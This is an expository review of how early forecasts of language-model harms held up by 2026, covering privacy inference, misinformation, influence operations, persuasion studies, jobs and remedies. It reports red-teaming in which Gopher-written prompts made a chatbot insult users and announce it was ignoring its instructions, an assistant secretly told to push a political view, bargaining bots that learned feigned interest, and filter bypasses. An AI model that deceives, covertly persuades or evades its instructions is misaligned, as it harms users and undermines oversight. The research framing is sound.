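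A third route for leaks opened when companies gave assistants a memory of their users, and neither version of the taxonomy described it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that books a work-trip hotel for a user with diabetes. The assistant never mentions the illness, but it asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the coordinator can guess the illness from these requests.

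To measure this, they stored records of one sensitive fact in an assistant's memory, had it reply to routine messages, and asked another model to guess the fact from the reply. Some guesses would be right by luck, so they subtracted the success rate for replies written without those records:

leakage = (share guessed with the records) − (share guessed without them)

All five assistants leaked private information. When told to protect the user's privacy, three of them stated the fact outright in fewer than 1% of cases, but their replies still revealed it indirectly in 16% to 25%. These figures are higher than they would be for a single reply, because Huang and colleagues collected five replies per case, allowed three guesses for each, and counted a leak if any guess was right. The privacy instruction hardly affected the quality of the assistants' help, so at least some of the clues had been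 unnecessary.

Researchers have paid less attention to inference than to memorisation. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy is about more than memorised data, found that only 5.8% of the published research it reviewed dealt with inferring facts about people indirectly. Removing someone's name from the training data does not prevent such inference. Weidinger and colleagues were right to separate inference from leaks, and by 2026 inference looked like the greater danger to an ordinary person.

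### Why likely is not the same as true

In the taxonomy, misinformation means false or misleading text that the user did not ask for. Deliberate disinformation is covered under malicious use. One cause of misinformation is false training text, as in the Sydney example. But Weidinger and colleagues argued that a model would make mistakes even if every sentence in its data were true. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", because the sentence resembles the true ones and the model has no record of who owns what.

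They also compared "birds can fly" with "birds cannot fly". (Penguins aside, the first is true.) The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on which words tend to appear together will treat them as similar. In the notation used earlier, the model needs to make

p(fly | birds cannot)

much smaller than

p(fly | birds can)

but "fly" often appears near "birds" in either case, and one small word has to outweigh that connection. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze tested this on two older models, ELMo and BERT, by giving them sentences with a missing word. The models tended to fill the gap in the same way whether or not the sentence contained "not".

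Those models were much smaller than GPT-3, and BERT was built to fill in missing words rather than to write text. Current chatbots get the bird example right. The example still explains well why a model's probabilities may not match the truth, but it is poor evidence that models can't learn to tell true statements from false ones.

### Was there a theoretical limit?

Weidinger and colleagues also suggested that there might be a theoretical limit to what a language model can learn. Whether "the sun is shining" is true depends on when and where somebody says it, and whether "I like you" is true depends on who says it. Training text often leaves out this context, so a model that learns only from text can't learn it, however much text it is trained on. They took this argument from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who held that a model needs *grounding*, a connection between words and something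 outside language.

The argument is sound for a program that receives only old text. Training data from 2021 can't show whether it is raining in Leeds this afternoon. A person in a windowless room couldn't tell either, but both the person and the program could find out from a weather service. The limit is on what the program can look up, and developers can change that by giving it today's date or a search engine. Weidinger and colleagues pointed to programs that did this, including DeepMind's RETRO and OpenAI's WebGPT.

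Lack of context also can't explain many of the mistakes that worried the researchers. The capital of Australia doesn't depend on who is asking, and the highest safe dose of a drug usually doesn't either. A wrong answer about the dose could kill someone. The correct answers to such questions are in the training data, often many times over, and the model has to produce them instead of the popular errors.

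They also predicted that larger models would not fully solve the problem. In 2021 they wrote that scale "will be insufficient", which they softened in 2022 to "likely insufficient". They cited a test by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. A larger model is better at learning what people write, including the myths they repeat. On most other factual questions, though, larger models did better, and the 2022 paper listed greater size among the ways to reduce misinformation.

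This claim has held up, but it was cautious, and nobody has tested it on its own because companies made their models larger while also training them on people's ratings of their answers and connecting them to the web. No large company now relies on scale alone to keep its chatbot accurate, which suggests that developers reached the same conclusion.

### When better answers are more dangerous

Weidinger and colleagues argued that a model which is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one which is right half the time, because its good answers would lead people to trust its false ones. If someone asks each model 1,000 questions, the better model gives 10 wrong answers, and a user who never checks will believe all of them. The worse model gives 500 wrong answers, so it misleads the user less only if they catch more than 490 of them, or 98%. Few people are that careful, but many would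 stop using a program that was wrong half the time. The argument holds for them, but not for people who keep using the program and check only now and then.

The harm also depends on the subject. In a test by doctors, a chatbot built on GPT-3 told an imaginary patient that they should kill themselves. One such mistake could do more harm than thousands of wrong answers about geography.

Voting is a useful test because the answers are public, they change often, and a mistake can keep someone from voting. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models in January 2024. Most of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. Four of the models gave a Nevada registration deadline weeks before the election, although the state had allowed people to register on election day since 2019. Many other American states have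 an earlier deadline, so the models may have given the common rule instead of the correct one, as GPT-3 did with the Namibian town.

NPR reported that in a newer test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of answers on voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or outdated (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit said it had got similar results on the public website.

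The fall from 51% to 14% probably reflects some improvement, but its size is uncertain because the two tests used different questions, models and judges. An error rate of 14% is still high for this purpose. If the errors were independent, a voter who asked five questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.86⁵). In 2021 a sceptical user might have expected nonsense from a chatbot, but by 2026 about half of American adults used one, and 42% of those users searched for information with it, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's article.

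OpenAI responded by no longer relying on what the model had learned in training. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, reported that from the autumn of 2026 ChatGPT would take its information on voter registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a non-partisan organisation. Weidinger and colleagues recommended using this kind of outside source. It may partly explain why ChatGPT did better than Claude and Copilot, though the models also differ in other ways.

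An average error rate can also hide differences between voters. One of the answers the experts got from Google's Gemini in the 2024 test was that no voting precinct existed for the postal code 19121, which covers a mostly Black neighbourhood in Philadelphia. A single answer can't establish a pattern. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who study chatbots' election answers told Hsu, for *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

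## Harms from how language models are used: misuse, conversation and the economy

The other three risk areas depend more on what people do with a model than on the text it produces. A criminal may use it to deceive others, a lonely person may trust it too much, and an employer may use it to replace staff. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues labelled only three of the twelve entries in these areas as observed. The other nine were forecasts, and by the end of 2026 there was enough evidence to check most of them.

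### Cheap text and expensive audiences

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make disinformation cheaper, because a propagandist could generate hundreds of posts and pick the best instead of writing each one. Some researchers thought hiring people would still cost less. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues saw the biggest danger as a false majority, in which thousands of invented citizens appear to hold the same opinion. Simpler software had already done this in 2017, when automated comments flooded an American public consultation on how internet providers should treat traffic.

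Writing is only part of the cost of propaganda. Suppose a campaign spends £20,000 on writing and £80,000 on building up fake accounts, finding publishers and avoiding detection. A model that did all the writing for free would cut the bill by only a fifth. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, similarly said in KQED's 2024 report *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

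In October 2026 OpenAI described two campaigns whose operators it had banned from ChatGPT. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The local researchers it recruited wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

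The Russians mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, though. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that they used it to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. In one report, they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested a ban on the entry of Bandera's supporters. OpenAI thought this might be the widest-reaching operation it had found, but the operation depended on deceiving a school, which people could do long before ChatGPT.

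The Iranian campaign relied more on the model. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would print. The operators also generated batches of short comments for social media, which attracted few likes or replies.

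Those comments were the closest thing in either campaign to the false majority that Weidinger and colleagues had feared, but hardly anybody saw them. The articles reached more people because the operators used the existing audiences of real publications. A Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026 also seems to have reached relatively few people, even though its operators had built an elaborate fake think tank, with stolen academic work and an index that made Russia look good.

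OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches on its own service. An operator who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with OpenAI, and a skilled operator may never be caught. The evidence is therefore more useful for learning how propagandists use AI than for estimating how much AI propaganda there is.

### Fraud, hacking and surveillance

The argument about cost is stronger for fraud. Weidinger and colleagues accepted that sending a million scam emails already cost almost nothing. The expense began when a victim replied, because a person then had to take over from the software. A model that could continue the conversation would let a gang identify the most gullible people before spending any time on them. A model trained on someone's old messages could also imitate that person and ask their relatives for money.

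Gangs now use language models for much of the work of running scams. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used AI to write scripts, impersonate people, translate messages and keep victims engaged. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian ring that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as the police. Translation lets gangs defraud people whose language none of their members speaks. It is still hard to tell how much more they steal by using models, because few victims know whether a person or a model wrote to them.

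Weidinger and colleagues included exam cheating in the same entry. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 18% of undergraduates said they had put AI-written text directly into assessed work.

They also expected models to need less and less human help to write code, including code for attacks. The developers behind Copilot, a coding assistant based on GPT-3, had warned that such tools might make it cheaper to produce malicious software that changes itself to avoid detection. In October 2025 CyberScoop reported OpenAI's finding that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, for example to develop malicious software or write more convincing emails. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of the steps in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded.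 This went further than the forecast, which covered writing code for attacks but not carrying them out.

The surveillance forecast is based on a language model's ability to learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples. Social networks use such programs to find hate speech. A government could use the same method to find criticism of itself, which once took huge numbers of human readers. People who expect this may censor themselves, even if the program never flags them.

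In February 2025 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described accounts, apparently from China, that had used or tried to use AI models in connection with what looked like a surveillance operation. A year later the company described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics. The model refused to help the same user plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI called the wider Chinese effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", which suggests that AI had not yet made repression cheap. The best evidence that it could comes from the researchers who used an AI agent to identify forum users for $1 to $4 each.

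### Treating a machine like a person

The fifth risk area is conversational agents. Until recently only people could hold a conversation, so users may assume that a program that can do so also has empathy, a stable identity or good judgement. In an invented example from the 2021 report, an anxious user asks for a therapist and the chatbot claims to be fully qualified as one. Users may also blame the chatbot when something goes wrong, which takes attention away from the company that built it.

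Weidinger and colleagues doubted that reminding people they are talking to a machine would be a sufficient remedy, because people apply social habits to a machine even when they know it is one. Psychologists call this a *mindless* response. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues asked people to work with a computer and then rate how well it had done. People gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when they answered on paper or on a different computer, as if they were being polite to it, but they denied this when asked. Youjeong Kim and Shyam Sundar later found that a more human-like agent made information seem more credible.

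Hedrih (2026), *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a newer experiment that tested reminders on written messages. Researchers showed more than 1,500 Americans messages about public policy, with labels naming either AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive with either one. This fits the idea of a mindless response, but it also fits the simpler explanation that readers judged the arguments on their merits and didn't care who had written them.

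Weidinger and colleagues also expected people to tell chatbots things they would otherwise keep private. In one study they cited, users disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. But some people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't think less of them. Alison Darcy, who founded the mental health company Woebot, said stigma was often the main reason people did not talk to somebody else. Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine might make those who trust it more careful, but it could also reassure people who are embarrassed and lead them to disclose more. Google's rule that its models must not pretend to be people therefore can't protect privacy by itself.

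People do confide in chatbots. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which more than a third of young people in 11 countries had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. The forecast also had a second step, in which companies use these confidences to make their products more addictive or to influence the user, but a survey of users can't show whether companies do this.

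The only observed risk in this area was that a submissive, female assistant teaches users to associate women with serving others. Weidinger and colleagues cited Emily Dinan and colleagues' distinction between an assistant that introduces a stereotype and one that agrees with a stereotype the user introduces. They also cited a report in which UNESCO criticized voice assistants' tolerant responses to sexual harassment. The leading text chatbots have mostly avoided obviously female names, and their voice versions usually offer a choice of voices. But in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Ani, a flirtatious female cartoon companion, so the stereotype has survived in at least some products.

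### How far a chatbot can change someone's mind

Weidinger and colleagues feared that a chatbot might learn to exploit people's biases without anyone telling it to. They cited a 2017 experiment in which Mike Lewis and colleagues trained programs to bargain over a set of objects, rewarding them for getting a good deal. The programs learned to get better deals by feigning interest in an object that had no value to them and later giving it up as a concession.

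By 2026 researchers were testing chatbots on thousands of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group who had chatted with a model about a non-political subject.

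| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments appeared to be more persuasive than the AI.

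The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

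Weidinger and colleagues had expected a human-like manner to win people's trust. But a large number of facts persuaded participants more than seeming human did, and participants found the slower, less persuasive AI more human-like.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

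Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found chatbots persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they tested seven models on 19,145 people, and the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), researchers trained small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. A company that controls its own chatbot therefore can't prevent others from building a persuasive one.

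All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers chose the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. The instructions told it to mention the subject only in passing, when a conversation about money, work or welfare led naturally to it.

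The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions normally differ. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the payment, the campaign would have shifted the result by roughly 1 percentage point and the open argument by roughly 21. The 1-point shift is small enough to have arisen by chance.

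The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret version had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the people with the secret version still never saw a mention. Low exposure explains only part of the result. If the campaign had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was about 0.057 (0.034 ÷ 0.6), less than a sixth of the effect of one open argument. Most of those who did see a mention saw only a few brief ones.

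A smaller test in the same study was less reassuring. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and secretly told some versions of it to favour social media. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A biased chatbot may therefore have little influence on users' opinions about subjects they never raise, but more on their opinions about those they ask about, such as which phone to buy or whom to vote for.

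### Companions

An AI companion has more opportunity to influence its user than an assistant does, because people use it for the conversation itself. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

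Loneliness may lead young people to an AI companion, or the companion may take up time they would have spent with friends. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had a human friend. AI therefore probably hasn't replaced friendship for most of them, but there could be a small group who depend on it heavily that the overall figures don't show.

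In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. The figure depends on how OpenAI defined attachment, and some of these users may not have been harmed. Still, Weidinger and colleagues were right that people would rely on chatbots for more than information.

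### The energy used to run models

In the sixth risk area, Weidinger and colleagues predicted that running language models would eventually use more energy than training them. A model is trained once and then, if it is popular, runs all day. They cited a claim by the chip maker Nvidia that running finished models made up 80% to 90% of all machine learning work. Training Gopher emitted about 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as 300 passengers flying from London to New York and back.

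Spending is a rough guide to how companies divide their computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with only about $2 billion going to running models for users and most of the rest to research and training. Both OpenAI's user numbers and its spending on new models have multiplied since then. The forecast may be right for a company that uses somebody else's model but wrong for one competing to build the next model.

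They also warned that greater efficiency might not reduce total energy use, because people do more of something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this *Jevons' paradox*. Google said in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, and that this figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. But its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Some of that growth came from training and from services unrelated to Gemini, so the figures are consistent with the paradox but do not prove it.

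The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the global total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. Most of that electricity did not go to language models, but AI was the main reason for the expected growth. The effect on the climate depends on how the electricity is generated. Data centres also need water for cooling, which matters more in dry regions.

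### Jobs

Weidinger and colleagues thought mass unemployment was a relatively low risk in the short to medium term. They worried more about which jobs would replace the lost ones. The new jobs might include well-paid work developing AI for a few people and badly paid work checking its output for many more. They also feared that the remaining jobs would get worse. For example, a customer service worker might spend all day approving a program's replies, at a faster pace and with hardly any human contact.

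Customer service was one of Weidinger and colleagues' main examples, and employment there has begun to fall. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This is close to the pattern that Weidinger and colleagues described, in which people keep working but earn less.

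Companies also cut staff for other reasons, so the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline. The decline also hasn't happened in every country. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that call centres and similar businesses in the Philippines had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. Some of the work may have moved there from more expensive countries.

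Such forecasts can change quickly. The 2021 report cited a US government agency's projection that demand for translators would grow rapidly despite better software, but by 2024 the same agency expected their number to grow by only 2% in ten years. There is much less evidence about job quality, since employment figures don't record whether a worker now supervises software or how much they dislike that work.

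### Creative work and access

A model can harm writers without copying a sentence. If it produces a passable fantasy novel in the style of Terry Pratchett, some readers may buy that instead of a new book by a living author. Copyright law doesn't protect a style. Weidinger and colleagues compared this to "patent-busting", in which a company makes a drug just different enough from a patented one to sell legally. They noted that the public can benefit, because the new drug may be cheaper. Cheap stories or textbooks could similarly help people who can't afford the originals.

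American courts have mostly considered a different question, whether companies may copy books to train their models. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled for AI companies under *fair use*, an exception that allows some copying without permission. One of them, Vince Chhabria, wrote that such copying would often be illegal, because a model could flood the market with competing works. The 2021 report made a very similar argument. Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it offered too little evidence that competing works had flooded the market for their books.

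Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, and it settled the claims over them for $1.5 billion. A court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. The payment was for acquiring pirated copies, so it did not compensate authors for competition from a model. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence could not claim fair use for training a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

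None of these cases shows how much income writers lost. Xiang Hui and colleagues looked for such losses on Upwork, a website for freelancers. After the release of ChatGPT, people in occupations such as copy-editing and copywriting got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. This early effect on commercial writing was fairly small, and it may not apply to novelists or musicians.

The taxonomy's last forecast was that language models would mainly benefit people who were already well off. A user needs a device, an internet connection and a language that the model handles well. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Claude use per working-age person was more than four times the world average in Singapore, and far lower in India and Nigeria. But OpenAI reported that month that ChatGPT was growing fastest in the poorest countries. Free chatbots have removed the price barrier for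 people with a phone, though about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

### The forecasts in 2026

The table's assessment of each forecast depends on whether the harm has appeared on a substantial scale and for the reason Weidinger and colleagues gave. This standard is stricter than their wording, because they mostly wrote that a harm "may" occur, which hardly any evidence could disprove.

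| Forecast | Result by late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper, more effective disinformation | Partly borne out | Propagandists save work and write better articles, but still struggle to find an audience |
| More effective fraud and scams | Partly borne out | Gangs use models to write to victims in many languages, but the extra losses are unknown |
| Help with malicious code | Borne out | Attackers use models to write code and, in at least one campaign, to run most of the attack |
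| Cheaper surveillance and censorship | Partly borne out | Users linked to the Chinese state have tried it, but their operations still need many people |
| Undue trust in human-like chatbots | Partly borne out | Some users become strongly attached, but surveys do not show how many come to harm |
| Disclosure of private facts | Partly borne out | Many young people confide in chatbots, but there is little evidence of how companies exploit this |
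| Manipulation in conversation | Partly borne out | Open argument is powerful, though the effect fades; hidden persuasion did little in ordinary use |
| More energy for running models than for training | Still unclear | OpenAI spent more on research and training in 2024, but use has grown since |
| Mass unemployment unlikely in the short term, but more inequality | Partly borne out | Call centre jobs have declined and many who leave earn less, but the cause is uncertain |
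| Worse jobs for people who work with AI | Still unclear | Employment figures do not measure the quality of work |
| Lost income for creative workers | Still unclear | Some freelancers earned less, but courts have not measured the wider effect |
| Unequal access to the benefits | Borne out | Rich countries use AI much more, although poorer ones may be catching up |

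## From a list of risks to tests and remedies

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues traced the harms on their list to a *point of origin*, the stage at which they arise, because the stage suggests where to intervene. If a model insults people because it learned from insults, its developers can start by changing the training text. That would do little about fraud, which begins with a person who wants to steal. The table gives their six points of origin, with an example remedy for each.

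| Point of origin | Harms that arise there | Example of a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Stereotypes, toxic language, leaks | Remove or rebalance text |
| Weak protection against memorising | Leaks of private information | Train with differential privacy |
| Training objective | False statements | Train further for accuracy |
| Computing needed | Environmental harm | Build smaller or more efficient models |
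| Deliberate misuse | Fraud, disinformation, surveillance | Restrict access, regulate |
| Who can use the model and build on it | Unequal benefits | Train in more languages |

They warned that a risk is not always best remedied where it originates, because a later stage can be easier to change. They also recommended using several remedies together.

### Four ways to protect a phone number

Suppose a woman posts her phone number on a web forum to sell a bicycle, and a company trains a language model on the page. Years later a stranger asks the model how to reach her, and it gives the number.

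The company could have redacted the page before training. A program can search billions of pages for strings of digits that look like phone numbers with fairly little computing. But it would miss a number written out in words, and it can't easily distinguish a private number from a plumber's business line, so it would also delete numbers that people want others to find. Redacting before training also doesn't help somebody who agreed to publish their details and changed their mind after training.

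*Differential privacy* changes the training instead of the text. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Let M be the training procedure, D a set of data, and D′ the same set without one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much likelier a result can become because of the record, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If both were zero, no record could have any effect, and the model would learn nothing. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting how far each record can move the model's parameters at each step of training, then adding random noise to hide the effect that remains.

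In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from start to finish. Its developers set ε at 2 and δ at about one in nine billion, and treated each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. A model that had never seen the woman's ten-digit number would produce it by chance about once in ten billion attempts. Training on her post could raise that rate to at most about 8.5 in ten billion (e² × 1 + 1.1).

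The guarantee is much weaker if the number appears in several records. With ten copies, e² becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the limit offers almost no protection. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that differential privacy might be impractical for text collected from the web, where people constantly copy and quote each other.

The noise also makes the model worse at learning rare facts that nobody wants to hide, such as the name of a small town. Google said VaultGemma was roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some developers save money by using differential privacy only when they adapt a finished model, for example to a hospital's letters. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a "false sense of security", because the method protects the letters but not the web pages used in the original training.

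A third option is to filter the output with a program that checks each reply and deletes phone numbers before the user sees them. Developers can add such a filter quickly and correct it when it fails. But it might also delete the number of a suicide helpline, and a user could get around it by asking for the digits as words. The model still stores the numbers, so anyone who can download it can run it without the filter.

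Finally, the company could limit access by keeping the model on its own computers, restricting how many questions each person can ask, and banning uses such as searching for people. These restrictions would have hindered Carlini and colleagues, whose search needed a huge number of passages, but the limit on questions would hardly affect a stranger who needs to ask only one. The restrictions would also hinder researchers who want to report leaks and developers who can't afford access.

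Weidinger and colleagues held the developers of language models mainly responsible for such remedies, partly because companies were turning research into products so fast that outsiders had little time to find problems. The same organisation often trained the model and built the product. For misinformation, they also wanted governments and civil society to act, since no company could solve it alone. They did not say how few leaks would make a model safe enough to release. They argued that the public should take part in setting that threshold, and left the design of the process to future research.

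### Would larger models behave better?

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which presented Gopher, tested whether harmful output decreased as models grew. The Gopher team compared versions with 44 million to 280 billion parameters.

To measure toxicity, they took about 10,000 of the sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had gathered from the web. They had each model continue every opening 25 times and scored the results with Perspective, the Google tool that had rated drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists. Larger models matched the tone of the opening more closely, so their continuations of toxic openings were more toxic, although this effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. When the models wrote without an opening, their toxicity was low at every size and slightly below that of the training data.

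Larger models were also better at recognising toxicity. Given a toxic comment and a harmless one, the full-sized Gopher could pick out the toxic one about 76% of the time after seeing 20 labelled examples, while the smallest models did no better than guessing.

The researchers turned Gopher into a chatbot by starting its prompt with a sample conversation and an instruction to be respectful. With this prompt, larger versions were usually slightly less toxic than smaller ones. But the instruction was easy to defeat. In a parallel study, Ethan Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write questions that would provoke the chatbot. The chatbot insulted the user, recited discriminatory jokes, and occasionally said it was ignoring its instructions before breaking them.

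Larger models were not consistently less biased. In one test, the models completed sentences such as "The nurse was a", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. They found no clear relation with size, and changing "was" to "is" altered the result, so the test partly measured the effect of its wording. Another test scored how positively the models wrote about different countries. Gopher often used words such as "flee" and "escape" about Syria. A model would score better on this test if it wrote equally positively about every country, but it would have to omit the war in Syria to do so.

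The result for dialect was clearer. At every size, the models were worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. As the models grew, their predictions improved at about the same rate for both dialects, so the gap did not close.

The Gopher team thought many harms would be easier to fix after the main training. Training a large model is expensive, so developers do it rarely, but they can adjust a filter or a shorter round of further training much more often. The right behaviour also depends on the product. A chatbot shouldn't insult its user, but a translation program has to translate the insults in a novel. The team made exceptions for leaks and weak performance in some languages, which developers could tackle in the main training. They admitted that if a later remedy failed in practice, the mistake would stay in the model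 until somebody trained a new one.

### What filtering removed

Three months earlier, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) had compared remedies at both stages, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on a large collection of web pages.

The first method removed pages with high Perspective scores before training. The strictest version kept only 22% of the pages. The second, an output filter, had the model write up to four continuations and stopped when a separate program rated one as harmless. The third, *steering*, adjusted the model's internal calculations as it wrote, to make its text less toxic. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would score above 0.5 on Perspective.

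| Method | After a toxic opening | After a harmless opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest filtering of the training data | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest data filtering and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each sample of text. The raters agreed that the methods made the models less toxic on average. But they often disagreed with Perspective about the text it still scored as highly toxic, and after the strongest treatments they judged most of that text harmless. One cause was that the names of groups raised Perspective's scores. In the output of the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the passages scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A company that kept lowering the score would therefore increasingly remove mentions of gay people instead of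 abuse.

The raters also disagreed with each other: their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This level is typical for judgements of toxicity, and it makes even the human ratings an uncertain standard.

Welbl and colleagues measured *loss* to find out what else the filters had removed. Loss is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a higher loss means the model predicts text less well. The strictest data filtering raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model to a third of its size would have.

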